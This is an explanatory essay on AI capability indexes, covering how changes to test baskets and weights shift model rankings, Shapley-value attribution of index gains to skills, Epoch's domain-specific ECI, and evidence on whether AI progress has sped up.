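The gains measured on the old and new baskets of tests can differ widely, because a basket's makers tend to remove tests on which the best models have little left to gain and add tests those models often fail. Recent progress then looks larger on the new basket, while early progress looks smaller because the oldest models would probably all score close to zero on today's tests.

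Replacing tests also means that scores from different versions of an index can't be compared directly. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reports that the best models scored 73 on version 3 of the index but 50 or below on version 4.0, although the models had not got worse. Version 4.0, which came out in January 2026, also dropped AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and no later version has included a test devoted to mathematics. Better mathematics can still raise a model's score on tests that cover several subjects, such as Humanity's Last Exam and its successor HLE-Diamond. But gains on FrontierMath itself have had no weight in the index, even as models have gone on to saturate FrontierMath's hardest level.

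One remedy is to link the two versions through a model that has a score on both, as statisticians do when they update a price index, but this can give the wrong result. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.9 on version 4.1.1 and 47 on version 4.3, a difference of 13.9 points. Adding that difference to GPT-6 Astra's score of 53 on the newer version gives 66.9 on the old scale, but Astra actually scored 61.2 there. The estimate is too high because the two models have different strengths, and Astra's count for more in the newer version. The ECI handles old tests better, since it can keep them in the fit to place older models even when they provide almost no information about new ones.

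Scores can change even when the weights stay the same. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to newer AI models for grading three tests and updated a fourth. Most models' scores moved by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points, nine times the gap between Astra and Sol on the same version.

Some of this instability may be unavoidable. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (2024), Zhang and Hardt compared benchmarks to elections, with tasks as the voters and models as the candidates. They studied seven benchmarks that combine scores and eleven that combine rankings. For each one, they measured how much the ranking of models varied between tasks, and how much the overall ranking shifted after changes that shouldn't matter, such as adding random labelling errors, which shrink the gaps between scores on a task but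 leave the models in the same order. The more the rankings varied between tasks, the less stable the overall ranking was.

If every test puts the models in the same order, the weights hardly matter. But if one model is better at mathematics and another at office work, a small change in weights can decide which comes first. An index could be very stable because it measures the same skill many times, so stability alone doesn't make it a good measure of overall progress. When an index covers many skills, the order of models with similar scores is likely to depend on details of its design.

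### GPT-6 Astra on different indexes

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra's position relative to two other leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol, changed from one index to the next within two weeks:

| Index | Astra | Fable 5.1 | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, version 4.1.1 | 61.2 | 65.7 | 60.9 |
| Artificial Analysis, version 4.3 | 53 | 53 | 47 |
| ECI, 16 September | 166 | 164 | 162 |

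OpenAI published the figures in the first row when it launched Astra on 3 September. A day later, Artificial Analysis (2026) used version 4.2 to rank Fable 5.1 first and Astra second, 4 points above Sol. Version 4.3 followed within days. Between the first row and the second, Astra's lead over Sol grew from 0.3 points to 6, and its 4.5-point deficit to Fable 5.1 disappeared.

Most of Astra's lead over Sol on version 4.3 can be traced to individual tests. The table below combines the weights Artificial Analysis announced for that version with the differences it reported in its review of Astra (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The figures for the two tests with Elo ratings are based on the assumption that 20 rating points equal one percentage point, the conversion the company uses for AA-Briefcase.

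| Test | Weight | Astra minus Sol, in percentage points | Effect on index |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 5% | +41 | +2.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | +19.2 | +1.9 |
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | +4.5 | +0.7 |
| AutomationBench-AA (business software) | 5% | +8.5 | +0.4 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 10% | +4 | +0.4 |
| GDP.pdf | 10% | +4 | +0.4 |
| GDPval-AA v2 | 10% | −2.3 | −0.2 |

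These effects add up to nearly the whole lead. The largest comes from a component with a stated weight of only 5%. It measures how often a model that can't answer a question correctly gives a false answer instead of saying that it doesn't know. This rate fell from 92% for Sol to 51% for Astra, which accounts for about a third of Astra's gain in "intelligence" on this version. That's a valuable improvement, but someone asking about progress in mathematics or coding would probably not expect it to contribute the most to the total. AA-Briefcase has three times the weight of this component but contributed only a third as much, because the models' converted ratings were close together.

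The same improvements should have helped Astra on version 4.1.1. Under the weights that Artificial Analysis (2026) published in June for version 4.1, the two AA-Omniscience components would have added about 2 points to Astra's lead. GDPval-AA, the company's version of OpenAI's GDPval, which had a weight of 20%, would have taken away about half a point. But Astra's total lead was only 0.3 points, so it must have done worse than Sol overall on the remaining tests, unless small differences in how the companies ran the models explain the gap.

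Version 4.2 of the index increased Astra's lead from 0.3 to 4 points. The two new tests, AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, added about 1.1 points. Greater weight on AA-Omniscience added another 0.5, and halving the weight of GDPval-AA added 0.2. Together, these changes explain about half of the increase. The rest must have come mainly from new weights and revised grading for the other tests that stayed in the index, such as τ³-Banking, a customer-service test whose weight fell from 14% to 5%.

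Version 4.3 then replaced τ³-Banking with AutomationBench-AA and updated Terminal-Bench from an older edition to Terminal-Bench 4.0. Astra's 19-point advantage on the new Terminal-Bench contributes 1.9 index points, so this change probably accounts for most of the final increase from 4 to 6 points.

The new tests also helped Astra catch up with Fable 5.1. Astra led it by 7 percentage points on GDP.pdf in the version 4.2 results and by 7 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and each lead is worth about 0.7 index points. Astra also did better on AutomationBench-AA, but Fable 5.1 led on AA-Briefcase, so the new tests probably explain less than half of the 4.5-point shift. The lower weight on GDPval-AA probably explains some of the rest. Fable 5.1's predecessor led that test by a wide margin in June, while Astra scored about 45 Elo points below Sol. Astra used 24 turns per task on it, compared with 45 for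 Sol and 60 for Fable 5.1, so it may have stopped too early.

The changes to the index gave more weight to tests with private questions or answers, which are harder for developers to game. These tests made up 40% of version 4.2, twice their share in version 4.1, and 45% of version 4.3. That is a good reason to prefer the newer version when choosing a model today, but it doesn't make the 6-point gap the true size of the advance from Sol to Astra.

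Astra scores higher than both models on the ECI, according to Epoch AI. The ECI includes two tests that the Intelligence Index does not, FrontierMath and ExploitBench (a test of turning software vulnerabilities into working attacks), and Astra set records on both. Epoch AI gives margins of about 3 points either side for recent leading models, so Astra's 2-point lead over Fable 5.1 is too small to show which is more capable. In Epoch AI's separate domain estimates, Astra is ahead in mathematics but behind Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

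The basket changed again in October 2026, when version 5 added Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks on a computer, with a weight of 15%. In November, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gave Astra a score of 57, four points more than on version 4.3. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 64.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science and Sol scored 22.4%. If Artificial Analysis got similar results, this test alone would put Astra 6.3 points ahead of Sol, more than its entire lead on version 4.3.

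## Dividing a rise in the index among skills

If an index is a weighted average, we can easily calculate how much of a rise in it comes from each skill. For other kinds of index, several reasonable procedures give different answers, so a reported share means little unless we know which procedure produced it.

An invented example can show how they differ. On a scale from 0 to 1, an old model scores 0.25 in mathematics and 0.36 in coding. Its successor scores 0.81 in mathematics and 0.49 in coding.

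### Weighted averages

In a weighted average, a domain contributes its weight times its change in score, as in the earlier example with four domains. With equal weights, the index here rises from 0.305 to 0.65, a gain of 0.345. The mathematics score rises by 0.56 and contributes 0.5 × 0.56 = 0.28, or 81% of the gain. The coding score rises by 0.13 and contributes 0.5 × 0.13 = 0.065, or 19%. The contributions always add up to the total gain, and mathematics contributes 0.28 however much the coding score changes.

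We can do the same with the Coding Agent Index from Artificial Analysis, which scores models as they work inside coding tools such as OpenAI's Codex. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55. For the last column below, we assume the index's three tests count equally, which fits the published totals.

| Test | Astra | Sol | Contribution to Astra's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
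| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 56% | 37% | +6.3 |
| SWE-Atlas-QnA | 62% | 54% | +2.7 |
| DeepSWE | 68% | 72% | −1.3 |

The contributions add up to 7.7 points, which matches the reported lead of 7, allowing for rounding. Astra did worse than Sol on DeepSWE, so the other two tests account for 117% of the lead. When some contributions are negative, points are easier to interpret than percentages.

### Why the order matters

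A plain average gives a middling score to a model that is brilliant at mathematics and hopeless at coding. Makers who don't want this can use the geometric mean instead, which for two scores is the square root of their product:

index = √(mathematics × coding)

A model that scores zero in either domain now gets zero overall. In the example, the index rises from √(0.25 × 0.36) = 0.30 to √(0.81 × 0.49) = 0.63, a gain of 0.33.

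To divide this gain, we can introduce the two improvements one at a time:

| Order | Old index | After one improvement | New index | Mathematics adds | Coding adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, then coding | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Coding, then mathematics | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.05 |

Each improvement adds 0.04 more when it comes last. The square root of the mathematics score rises from 0.5 to 0.9, a gain of 0.4, and that of the coding score rises from 0.6 to 0.7, a gain of 0.1. The index is the product of these two square roots, so its rise has three parts:

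0.33 = (0.4 × 0.6) + (0.5 × 0.1) + (0.4 × 0.1) = 0.24 + 0.05 + 0.04

The final 0.04 appears only because both scores improved. If we add the improvements one at a time, whichever comes last gets credit for all of it. But the new model made both improvements at once, so neither order is correct.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has the same property. A test's effective weight in a fitted index depends on the model's scores, including its scores on other tests, so the effect of a better mathematics result depends on whether we have already counted the gains in coding.

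### Leaving one domain out

One way to avoid choosing an order is to ask how much lower the new index would be if a single domain had not improved. This is the leave-one-domain-out method:

contribution = new index − index with this domain at its old score and all others at their new scores

With mathematics at its old score, the new model's index would be 0.35, so mathematics contributes 0.63 − 0.35 = 0.28. With coding at its old score, the index would be 0.54, so coding contributes 0.09. These contributions add up to 0.37, more than the whole rise of 0.33, because both include the shared 0.04.

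We can't treat these results as shares of the rise, because 85% and 27% add up to 112%, though that doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know how much of the rise depended on mathematics. The total can be much further from 100%. Suppose an index equals the lower of a model's two domain scores, and both rise from 0.2 to 0.6. If either score had stayed at 0.2, the index would have too, so each domain gets credit for the entire rise. If the index equals the higher score instead, neither domain gets any credit, because the other would have produced the same rise alone.

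It also matters that the domain stays in the index at its old score. If we delete mathematics, only coding remains, and the index rises by 0.13, which is 0.20 less than with both domains. If we delete coding, the index rises by 0.56, which is 0.23 more than with both. Coding's contribution would then be −0.23, even though the model got better at it. Deleting a domain shows whether it improved faster or slower than the rest, not how much it added to the index.

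### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed another solution in 1953, for games in which several players earn something together and have to divide it. The Shapley value gives each player the average of what they add over every order in which the players could join. In our case the players are domains. With only two of them there are two orders, so the Shapley value is a simple average, as *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026) notes:

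- mathematics: (0.24 + 0.28) / 2 = 0.26
- coding: (0.09 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.07

These add up to 0.33, so we can call them shares, with 79% for mathematics and 21% for coding. Averaging splits the shared 0.04 equally between the two skills.

For n domains, the general formula is

contribution of d = Σ [k!(n − k − 1)! / n!] × [index(S with d) − index(S)]

The sum runs over every group S of the other domains, including the empty group, and k is the number of domains in S. Index(S) is the index with new scores for the domains in S and old scores for the rest. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the domains in S come before d. Ten domains have over 3.6 million orders but only 1,024 groups, so a computer can do the calculation easily.

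Shapley showed that this is the only rule with the following four properties. The contributions add up to the total change in the index. Two domains with interchangeable effects on the index get equal amounts, and a domain whose score never affects the index gets nothing. If we average two indexes, each domain's contribution to the combined index is the average of its contributions to the two. When the index is a weighted average of domain scores, each domain's Shapley value is simply its weight times the change in its score.

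These are good reasons to prefer it when someone needs shares that add up, but the equal split is still a convention. The averaged figure can also hide differences between situations that a researcher may want to tell apart. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* raises this objection for the statistical method that economists use to explain gaps between groups, where the answer depends on which group serves as the reference.

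The objection applies to AI indexes too. Suppose again that mathematics and coding both rise from 0.2 to 0.6. Whether the index is the plain average of the two scores or the lower of them, it rises by 0.4, and the Shapley value is 0.2 for each domain. But improving only one skill would have raised the average by 0.2 and left the lower score unchanged. A laboratory deciding whether to work on one skill or both would need to know about this difference, so it's worth publishing the results for each order along with the Shapley value.

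The way we group skills can also change the shares. In the index based on the lowest score, suppose we split mathematics into algebra and geometry, and both also rise from 0.2 to 0.6. The credit is now divided equally among three domains, so mathematics gets two-thirds of it instead of half, even though the model and the index haven't changed.

Each skill's share also depends on the unit. We have measured the rise in points, but we could measure proportional growth by taking logarithms. The logarithm of a geometric mean is a plain average of the logarithms of the scores, so the order in which the skills improve no longer matters. The index grows by a factor of 2.1, and mathematics accounts for 79.2% of the growth in its logarithm, compared with 78.8% from the Shapley calculation in points. The difference is tiny, but points are not the only sensible unit. *Quantifying redundancies and synergies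 with measures of inequality* (2024) finds a related problem with the Atkinson index, a measure of inequality, and concludes that the way we add contributions in a Shapley calculation should depend on the measure for the results to be consistent.

None of these procedures can show what caused the scores to rise. If the new model's coding had improved only as a side effect of mathematics training, the Shapley value for coding would still be 0.07, because the calculation uses only the scores. The intermediate values also come from arithmetic alone, since nobody built a model with the new mathematics score and the old coding score, and it may not be possible to build one.

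The Shapley rule could divide a rise in the index among its causes if it had the right inputs. A laboratory could train four models: one with no added data, one with added mathematics, one with added coding, and one with both. Averaging the gain from each type of data over the two orders in which they could be added would divide the effect of the training between them, including any spillover between skills. Each further type of data would double the number of models to train, so the method would soon become too expensive for large models.

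### How Epoch estimates ability in one domain

Epoch AI publishes separate ECI values for mathematics (Math-ECI) and software engineering (SWE-ECI). Epoch designed them to show whether a model is better or worse in a domain than its general ability would suggest, not to divide the general index among skills.

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes the current method. Epoch fixes each benchmark's difficulty and slope at the values estimated in the general index. It then finds the capability that best fits each model's scores within the domain alone, using the same equation and least-squares method as the general index. If a model's result on one mathematics benchmark implies a capability of 170 and its result on another implies 166, its estimated mathematics capability will fall between the two.

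Epoch then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet again scores 130 and GPT-5 again scores 150. These two models therefore can't appear to be specialists in anything. If GPT-5 is unusually good at mathematics, the rescaling hides this and makes other models look weaker at it.

To calculate the margins of error, Epoch uses many possible sets of difficulties and slopes from the general index, typically 1,000. For each set, it randomly resamples a model's benchmark results within the domain ten times, so that the same result can be drawn more than once, and estimates the capability again each time. The 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of all these estimates, typically 10,000.

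A model needs scores on only two benchmarks in a domain to get a value. With only two, resampling can't reveal much, because half of the resamples contain both results and the other half contain one of them twice. If the two benchmarks agree, the interval may be narrow even though a third benchmark could have given a very different result.

Epoch also publishes a Cyber ECI, which needs a different procedure because the general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks. Epoch adds 34 of them and refits the whole index before estimating the domain values. Some models, such as an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, have a Cyber ECI but no general one. The general index is a poor measure of progress in cybersecurity because, with so few cybersecurity benchmarks, that progress can have only a small accounting share in it, however fast models improve.

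### Why the domain values can't be turned into shares

Epoch AI warns against plotting Math-ECI and SWE-ECI over several years to see which rises faster, because its method makes every domain rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

To see why, imagine three generations of models with general ECIs of 130, 140 and 150, and three mathematics tests. Each generation gets half the questions right on a different test, so the fit gives the tests difficulties of about 130, 140 and 150. When we use those difficulties to estimate mathematical ability, the three generations also come out at about 130, 140 and 150. They would get these values whether each test was slightly harder than the last or required an enormous advance in mathematics. The same happens in software, so the two lines have about the same slope even if one field is moving much faster. Rescaling to the anchor models has a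 similar effect, because it sets the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 at 20 points in every domain.

The same feature rules out using these values to calculate long-run shares of progress. If Math-ECI and SWE-ECI both rise by 20 points, mathematics and software haven't necessarily contributed equally to the general index. Their contributions also depend on their effective weights, which the domain values don't include, and on the many benchmarks that belong to neither domain.

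But the method can still reveal a model that departs from the usual pattern. The difficulties reflect the combined results of all the models, so one model with exceptional mathematics scores will stand out. Epoch says the values can also show a one-off jump, or one company's models going from worse than expected to better than expected in a domain.

### Claude and GPT-6 Astra in mathematics and software

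Anthropic's Claude models have tended to be better at software engineering and worse at mathematics than their general ECIs suggest, according to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026). The analysis covers Claude models with at least two benchmarks in each domain. The software advantage appears in most generations, including recent ones. The math weakness may be fading, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 have Math-ECIs within a point of their general ECIs, while earlier models had larger gaps. Epoch researchers have nicknamed a related pattern "Claudiness", discussed under spillover.

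These gaps compare Claude with other AI models, not with people. A negative gap in mathematics means that other models with the same general ECI usually do better on the mathematics tests. It doesn't mean that mathematics is harder for Claude than programming in any absolute sense, or that Claude trails on every mathematics benchmark. Epoch published the analysis in May 2026, and by 12 June Claude Fable 5 led the corrected version of FrontierMath, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

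GPT-6 Astra has the opposite profile. In September 2026, Epoch AI gave it a general ECI of 166, a record Math-ECI of 170 and a SWE-ECI of 164. This means Astra did as well on mathematics tests as we would expect from a model with a general ECI of 170, and as well on software tests as we would expect from one with 164. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 and a difficulty of 166, those two models would score 60% and 45%, a difference large enough to notice in use. Claude Fable 5.1 had a lower general ECI than Astra, at 164, but a higher SWE-ECI, at 167.

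It is less certain that Fable 5.1 is better than Astra at software. Estimates for a single domain use fewer tests than the general index, so their margins of error are probably wider than the roughly 3 points Epoch gives for the index. But overlapping margins can make a comparison look more doubtful than it is. For example, if Epoch has overestimated the difficulty of a test that both models took, both scores will be too high, and the gap between them may hardly change.

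On the general index, Astra's September lead over Fable 5.1 was smaller than the margins of error. By November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), writing in *The Epoch Brief*, had used the new Bayesian method to put the probability that Astra was the more capable model at 99%. A similar direct comparison for software would be more useful than two separate intervals. Astra's general ECI had also risen from 166 in September to 169 by then, so its September domain values should be compared only with its September score.

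### A refit that would give shares

In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 on the ECI. That is five points above Astra and, according to Bogaart and colleagues, more than the earlier trend would have predicted. People will ask how much of those five points came from coding, or from mathematics.

We could answer this by applying the Shapley value to the scores behind the index. The calculation would go as follows:

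1. Find the benchmarks on which both models have scores, and sort them into mathematics, software and everything else.
2. Hold the difficulties and slopes fixed, and estimate each model's ability from these benchmarks alone. The difference between the two estimates is the rise to divide.
3. Replace Fable 5.2's mathematics scores with Astra's, and estimate the ability again. The drop is the leave-one-domain-out contribution of mathematics.
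4. Repeat this for every combination of old and new scores in the three groups, which takes eight estimates in all, and average over the six possible orders.

The result would be a set of contributions that add up to the rise. Calculating them would take little compute, since even fitting the original index from scratch took only a few seconds. The main difficulty is missing data. If the two models share only a few benchmarks, their difference on those benchmarks may not be close to the published five points, and a skill's share of that difference may be a poor guide to its share of the published one.

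A broader question is whether AI progress would look as fast if nobody had tested mathematics. To answer it, we would remove every mathematics benchmark from the data and estimate all the difficulties, slopes and abilities again. We could not reuse the old difficulties, because the mathematics scores helped determine them.

We would then have to compare the two indexes carefully, because if we set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150 on both, the rise between those two models is 20 points by definition. We could still compare progress after GPT-5. Astra is 19 points above GPT-5 on the general index. If it were only 12 points above GPT-5 on the index without mathematics, then much of the apparent progress since GPT-5, relative to the progress before it, would depend on including mathematics tests. As in the two-score example, removing the mathematics tests would show how far mathematics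 had outpaced the other domains, but not its full contribution, which could be large even if every domain had improved at the same rate.

It is unclear whether anyone has published either of these refits for the ECI. Epoch AI's online explorer for the domain-specific values comes close, because users can design their own variants as well as view the ones for mathematics and software. A variant without the mathematics benchmarks would help check how much a particular model's score depends on mathematics. But if it uses the same method as Math-ECI and SWE-ECI, it will keep the benchmark difficulties from the general index and rise at the same overall pace, so it won't show how much of several years' progress came from mathematics.

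## Comparing rates of progress in mathematics, software and other fields

We can't use Epoch's separate values for mathematics and software to tell which field is improving faster, because its method makes both rise at the same overall pace. To compare the rates, we need results on particular tests, and few sets of results are good enough.

The scores in each field should come from the same models over the same period, run under similar conditions. Shi and colleagues collected the best published scores for the benchmarks in their study and found that only 16 of the 54 shared at least one model or agent setup with their own runs. Some of the published records came from specialised models or runs that used more computing power. As a result, a field can seem to speed up merely because a later test used more computing power.

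Each field also needs several tests on which old models can score above zero and new ones haven't reached the maximum. Otherwise the trend will flatten at one end, even if the models improve steadily. Only models that set a new record move the frontier, so a rate is often estimated from fewer than 20 models and needs a realistic margin of error. The hardest part is choosing a unit, because a gain of one unit should represent the same amount of progress at every level and in every field.

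### How the unit changes the ranking

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra allow a comparison with the same two models in both fields. From Sol to Astra, the score on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from 83.0% to 97.6%, and the score on the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose from 37.3% to 57.9%. Which field improved more depends on the unit:

| Unit | Gain in mathematics | Gain in coding | Larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|
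| Percentage points | 14.6 | 20.6 | Coding |
| Log-odds | 2.1 | 0.8 | Mathematics |
| Doublings of the time horizon (invented slopes) | 1.1 | 1.7 | Coding |

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of a model's successes to its failures. This ratio rose more than eightfold in mathematics, from 4.9 to 40.7, and a little more than doubled in coding, from 0.6 to 1.4.

The last row uses the equation behind METR's time horizons, which Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, set out in roughly this form:

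ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

Here p is the model's probability of success on a task that takes a skilled person t minutes, a reflects how capable the model is, and b is how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which the right-hand side is zero. If an improvement adds the same amount to the log-odds at every task length, the number of times the horizon doubles is that amount divided by b. For the table, we assumed a b of 2 in mathematics and 0.5 in coding. If we had swapped these values, mathematics would have come out far ahead.

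The log-odds ranking is fragile, since one more wrong answer would have cut Astra's gain in mathematics from 2.1 to 1.4. Log-odds also leave out each test's slope, which the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) accounts for.

Time horizons use the same unit, minutes of human work, in every field, but equal multiples of a horizon needn't represent equal progress. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a person needs. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 AIs on 228 software tasks and let the data determine the shape of the curve instead. Their curve was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve also predicted held-out results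 better than the straight line did.

This affects how we read the recent speed-up in time horizons. According to the METR data in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, horizons rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 39 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. Most of that rise falls within the flat stretch. If we measured difficulty instead of minutes, progress before o1 would probably look slower and the later speed-up sharper.

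There is another reason to be careful with the early part of the curve. One participant in the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) called the numbers from before 2024 "flaky" because it is hard to time people accurately on very short tasks.

### Epoch's test for a speed-up

We can avoid part of the unit problem by comparing each field with its own past. If progress in mathematics doubles its pace, it does so whether we count in large units or small ones, although stretching one end of the scale would still change the result. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) takes this approach with four measures:

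| Measure | What it covers | Sped up? |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | Benchmarks from many domains | Yes |
| METR's 50% time horizon, as a logarithm | Software tasks | Yes |
| Combined mathematics index | MATH Level 5, OTIS Mock AIME, FrontierMath and results from MathArena | Yes |
| WeirdML V2 index | Unusual machine-learning tasks | No |

Epoch built the last two indexes itself. It used the same kind of model as the ECI, but fitted it to individual questions, so each question has its own difficulty and slope. It then scaled both indexes to the ECI's two anchor models. As a result, the study can show whether progress in mathematics has sped up, but not whether it is faster than progress on the other measures.

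For each measure, Epoch compared eight curves:

- a single straight line
- two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest
- a line with at most one break, at a date that the data determine
- a line whose slope grows slowly, with the logarithm of time
- a quadratic curve
- a power law
- an exponential curve
- a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date

Time horizons are already in logarithms here, so an exponential curve would mean that the doubling time itself keeps shrinking.

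A flexible curve can always match past data more closely than a simple one, so Epoch judged the curves by how well they predicted results that weren't used to fit them. In a method called expanding-window validation, it fitted each curve to the early data, measured its errors on later models, added one more data point, and repeated. The first window for the ECI ended in June 2024, and the main score was the typical error over the following six months. The broad conclusions stayed the same across four ways of choosing the data points, such as using only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

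On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, progress has been faster than a single line from 2023 onwards would suggest. Across the three measures, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. But several other accelerating curves did almost as well on each measure, so Epoch doesn't claim to know the exact growth rate. This uncertainty matters for forecasts because a straight line and a hyperbola that look alike today will soon diverge widely.

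The validation was not completely blind either, because researchers already knew that reasoning models had done well when they proposed a curve with a separate line for them. Epoch also notes that developers began to use more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer at about the same time, so the label "reasoning" may cover several changes. Whether AI's own contribution to research played a part is a separate question.

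The agreement between the ECI, the mathematics index and METR's time horizons is less convincing because the measures share data. FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME are included in both the ECI and the mathematics index, and the current ECI includes METR's time horizons. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises the broader objection that people design benchmarks with current models in mind, so the 2024 speed-up in both the ECI and time horizons could come from a flaw they share. That is a good reason not to count the two as independent confirmation, but dismissing the speed-up would require evidence of a specific flaw.

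Epoch cautions that the three measures on which progress sped up focus heavily on programming and mathematics, and that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

WeirdML is a poor test of this idea because its tasks involve writing code and a computer scores the results. A lack of automatic checking therefore can't explain why progress there didn't speed up. Epoch suggests that the benchmark's restrictions may be responsible. A model gets only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and recent training hasn't focused on working under such conditions. If this is right, a speed-up in coding may not extend to all kinds of coding. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so Epoch could easily have missed a change of pace.

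### How fast the ECI is rising

Epoch AI later repeated the analysis for the ECI with data from 1 September 2026. Since September 2024, the frontier for reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. The fit uses 13 record-setting reasoning models, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5, and 10 non-reasoning ones, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5.

The jump between the two lines is also large. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the other at about 132.6, a difference equal to almost nine months of progress at the older rate.

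An earlier Epoch page, the one with the METR data on o1, gives different figures:

| | Earlier page | Later page |
|---|---|---|
| Slower rate, points a year | 8.3 | 6 |
| Faster rate, points a year | 15.5 | 14 |
| Faster trend starts | 8 April 2024 | 12 September 2024 |
| Shape | One line with a bend | Two separate lines |
| Period of the data | December 2021 to December 2025 | March 2023 to June 2026 |

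The starting dates differ mainly because of the shape of the fitted line. A line with a bend can't jump, so it has to steepen before the first reasoning models came out in order to reach their level. We can check this by extending the two separate lines in the later data backwards. They meet in early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model came out. The earlier page gives a 90% interval for the bend of March 2023 to August 2024, but this is based on the assumption that there was no jump, so it doesn't show that the speed-up began before reasoning models.

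The slower rates differ partly because the earlier page includes older models. It shows the frontier rising by about 7 points between GPT-3.5 in March 2022 and GPT-4 a year later. The later page starts with GPT-4 and shows a gain of less than 1.5 points in the 13 months to GPT-4 Turbo. Starting just before this slow period makes its trend flatter. Epoch reports that leaving out the older models doesn't substantially change the earlier page's conclusions, but that page's margins are wide in any case, and the faster rate could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.1 times the slower one.

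Astra is a small test of the newer trend because it came out after Epoch had fitted the line. The line predicted a score of 165.3 on Astra's release date, and Astra scored 166. By November, the line would have risen only two or three points, so Claude Fable 5.2's five-point lead over Astra was larger than expected. But one model is too little evidence for another change of pace, because individual models often fall a few points above or below the line.

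### Time horizons in other fields

If time horizons in other fields grow about as fast as they do in software, that would be some evidence of general progress. The rate in software depends on the period measured. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites METR's estimate of one doubling every 196 days over 2019–2025 (95% interval 162 to 223). Since 2023, the horizon has doubled every 131 days (interval 107 to 161). Over a year, the first rate multiplies the horizon by about 3.6 and the second by 6.9. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) explains that the longer trend combines two sets of tasks because METR didn't run GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on its newer set.

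In 2025, METR compared progress across nine benchmark domains. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, report that the doubling times were broadly similar to the seven months METR had found for software. The time horizons themselves differed much more than the doubling times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* predicts that horizons across all economically valuable tasks will range over several orders of magnitude.

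Using a computer through its screen was an outlier in 2025. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* cites OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks that take people a median of about 112 seconds. The best AI systems then scored a little over 40%, which suggests a 50% horizon of less than two minutes, while the best horizons on METR's software tasks were around an hour. That thirtyfold gap is about five doublings, so at seven months per doubling, computer use would have been almost three years behind software even if both were improving at the same rate. OSWorld scores have risen since then, so this gap describes only 2025.

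*Think Fast* (2026) compares time horizons across categories of tasks under an unusual condition, in which models have to answer without first writing out their reasoning. The doubling times range from 246 days in the fastest category to 387 in the slowest, which means that time horizons multiply by about 2.8 and 1.9 a year. Several categories contain only a few benchmarks, so this spread may be mostly noise. Pooling all the categories and adding longer tasks still leaves a wide interval, from 155 to 612 days around an estimate of 319.

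Without written reasoning, growth was slower than on METR's software tasks, and an exponential described it better than a hyperbola. This is consistent with reasoning having caused the speed-up. However, the two studies use different tasks, which could explain part of the difference in growth.

### Fields that are hard to grade

OpenAI's GDPval provides the best evidence about ordinary professional work. Its full version has 1,320 tasks, and professionals with an average of 14 years' experience compare the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. The best model of 2025 matched or beat the expert on just under half of the tasks. Performance roughly tripled between the 2024 and 2025 generations of models. Margondai and colleagues trust this trend more than the level of performance, partly because the graders often disagreed with each other.

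That is rapid progress in work that a computer can't easily grade, so AI is also advancing outside mathematics and code. But two generations of models give us only one rate of progress. We would need comparable results from earlier models to know whether progress has sped up.

The evidence is thinner still for physical work. Margondai and colleagues cite a finding from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that robots succeed at 12% of real household tasks. This shows that robots are far behind people, but we can't calculate a rate of progress from a single figure. Another of the interviewed AI researchers pointed out that confirming a result in drug discovery can take months or years of laboratory work. By the time such a test is finished, several newer models may have replaced the one that proposed the drug.

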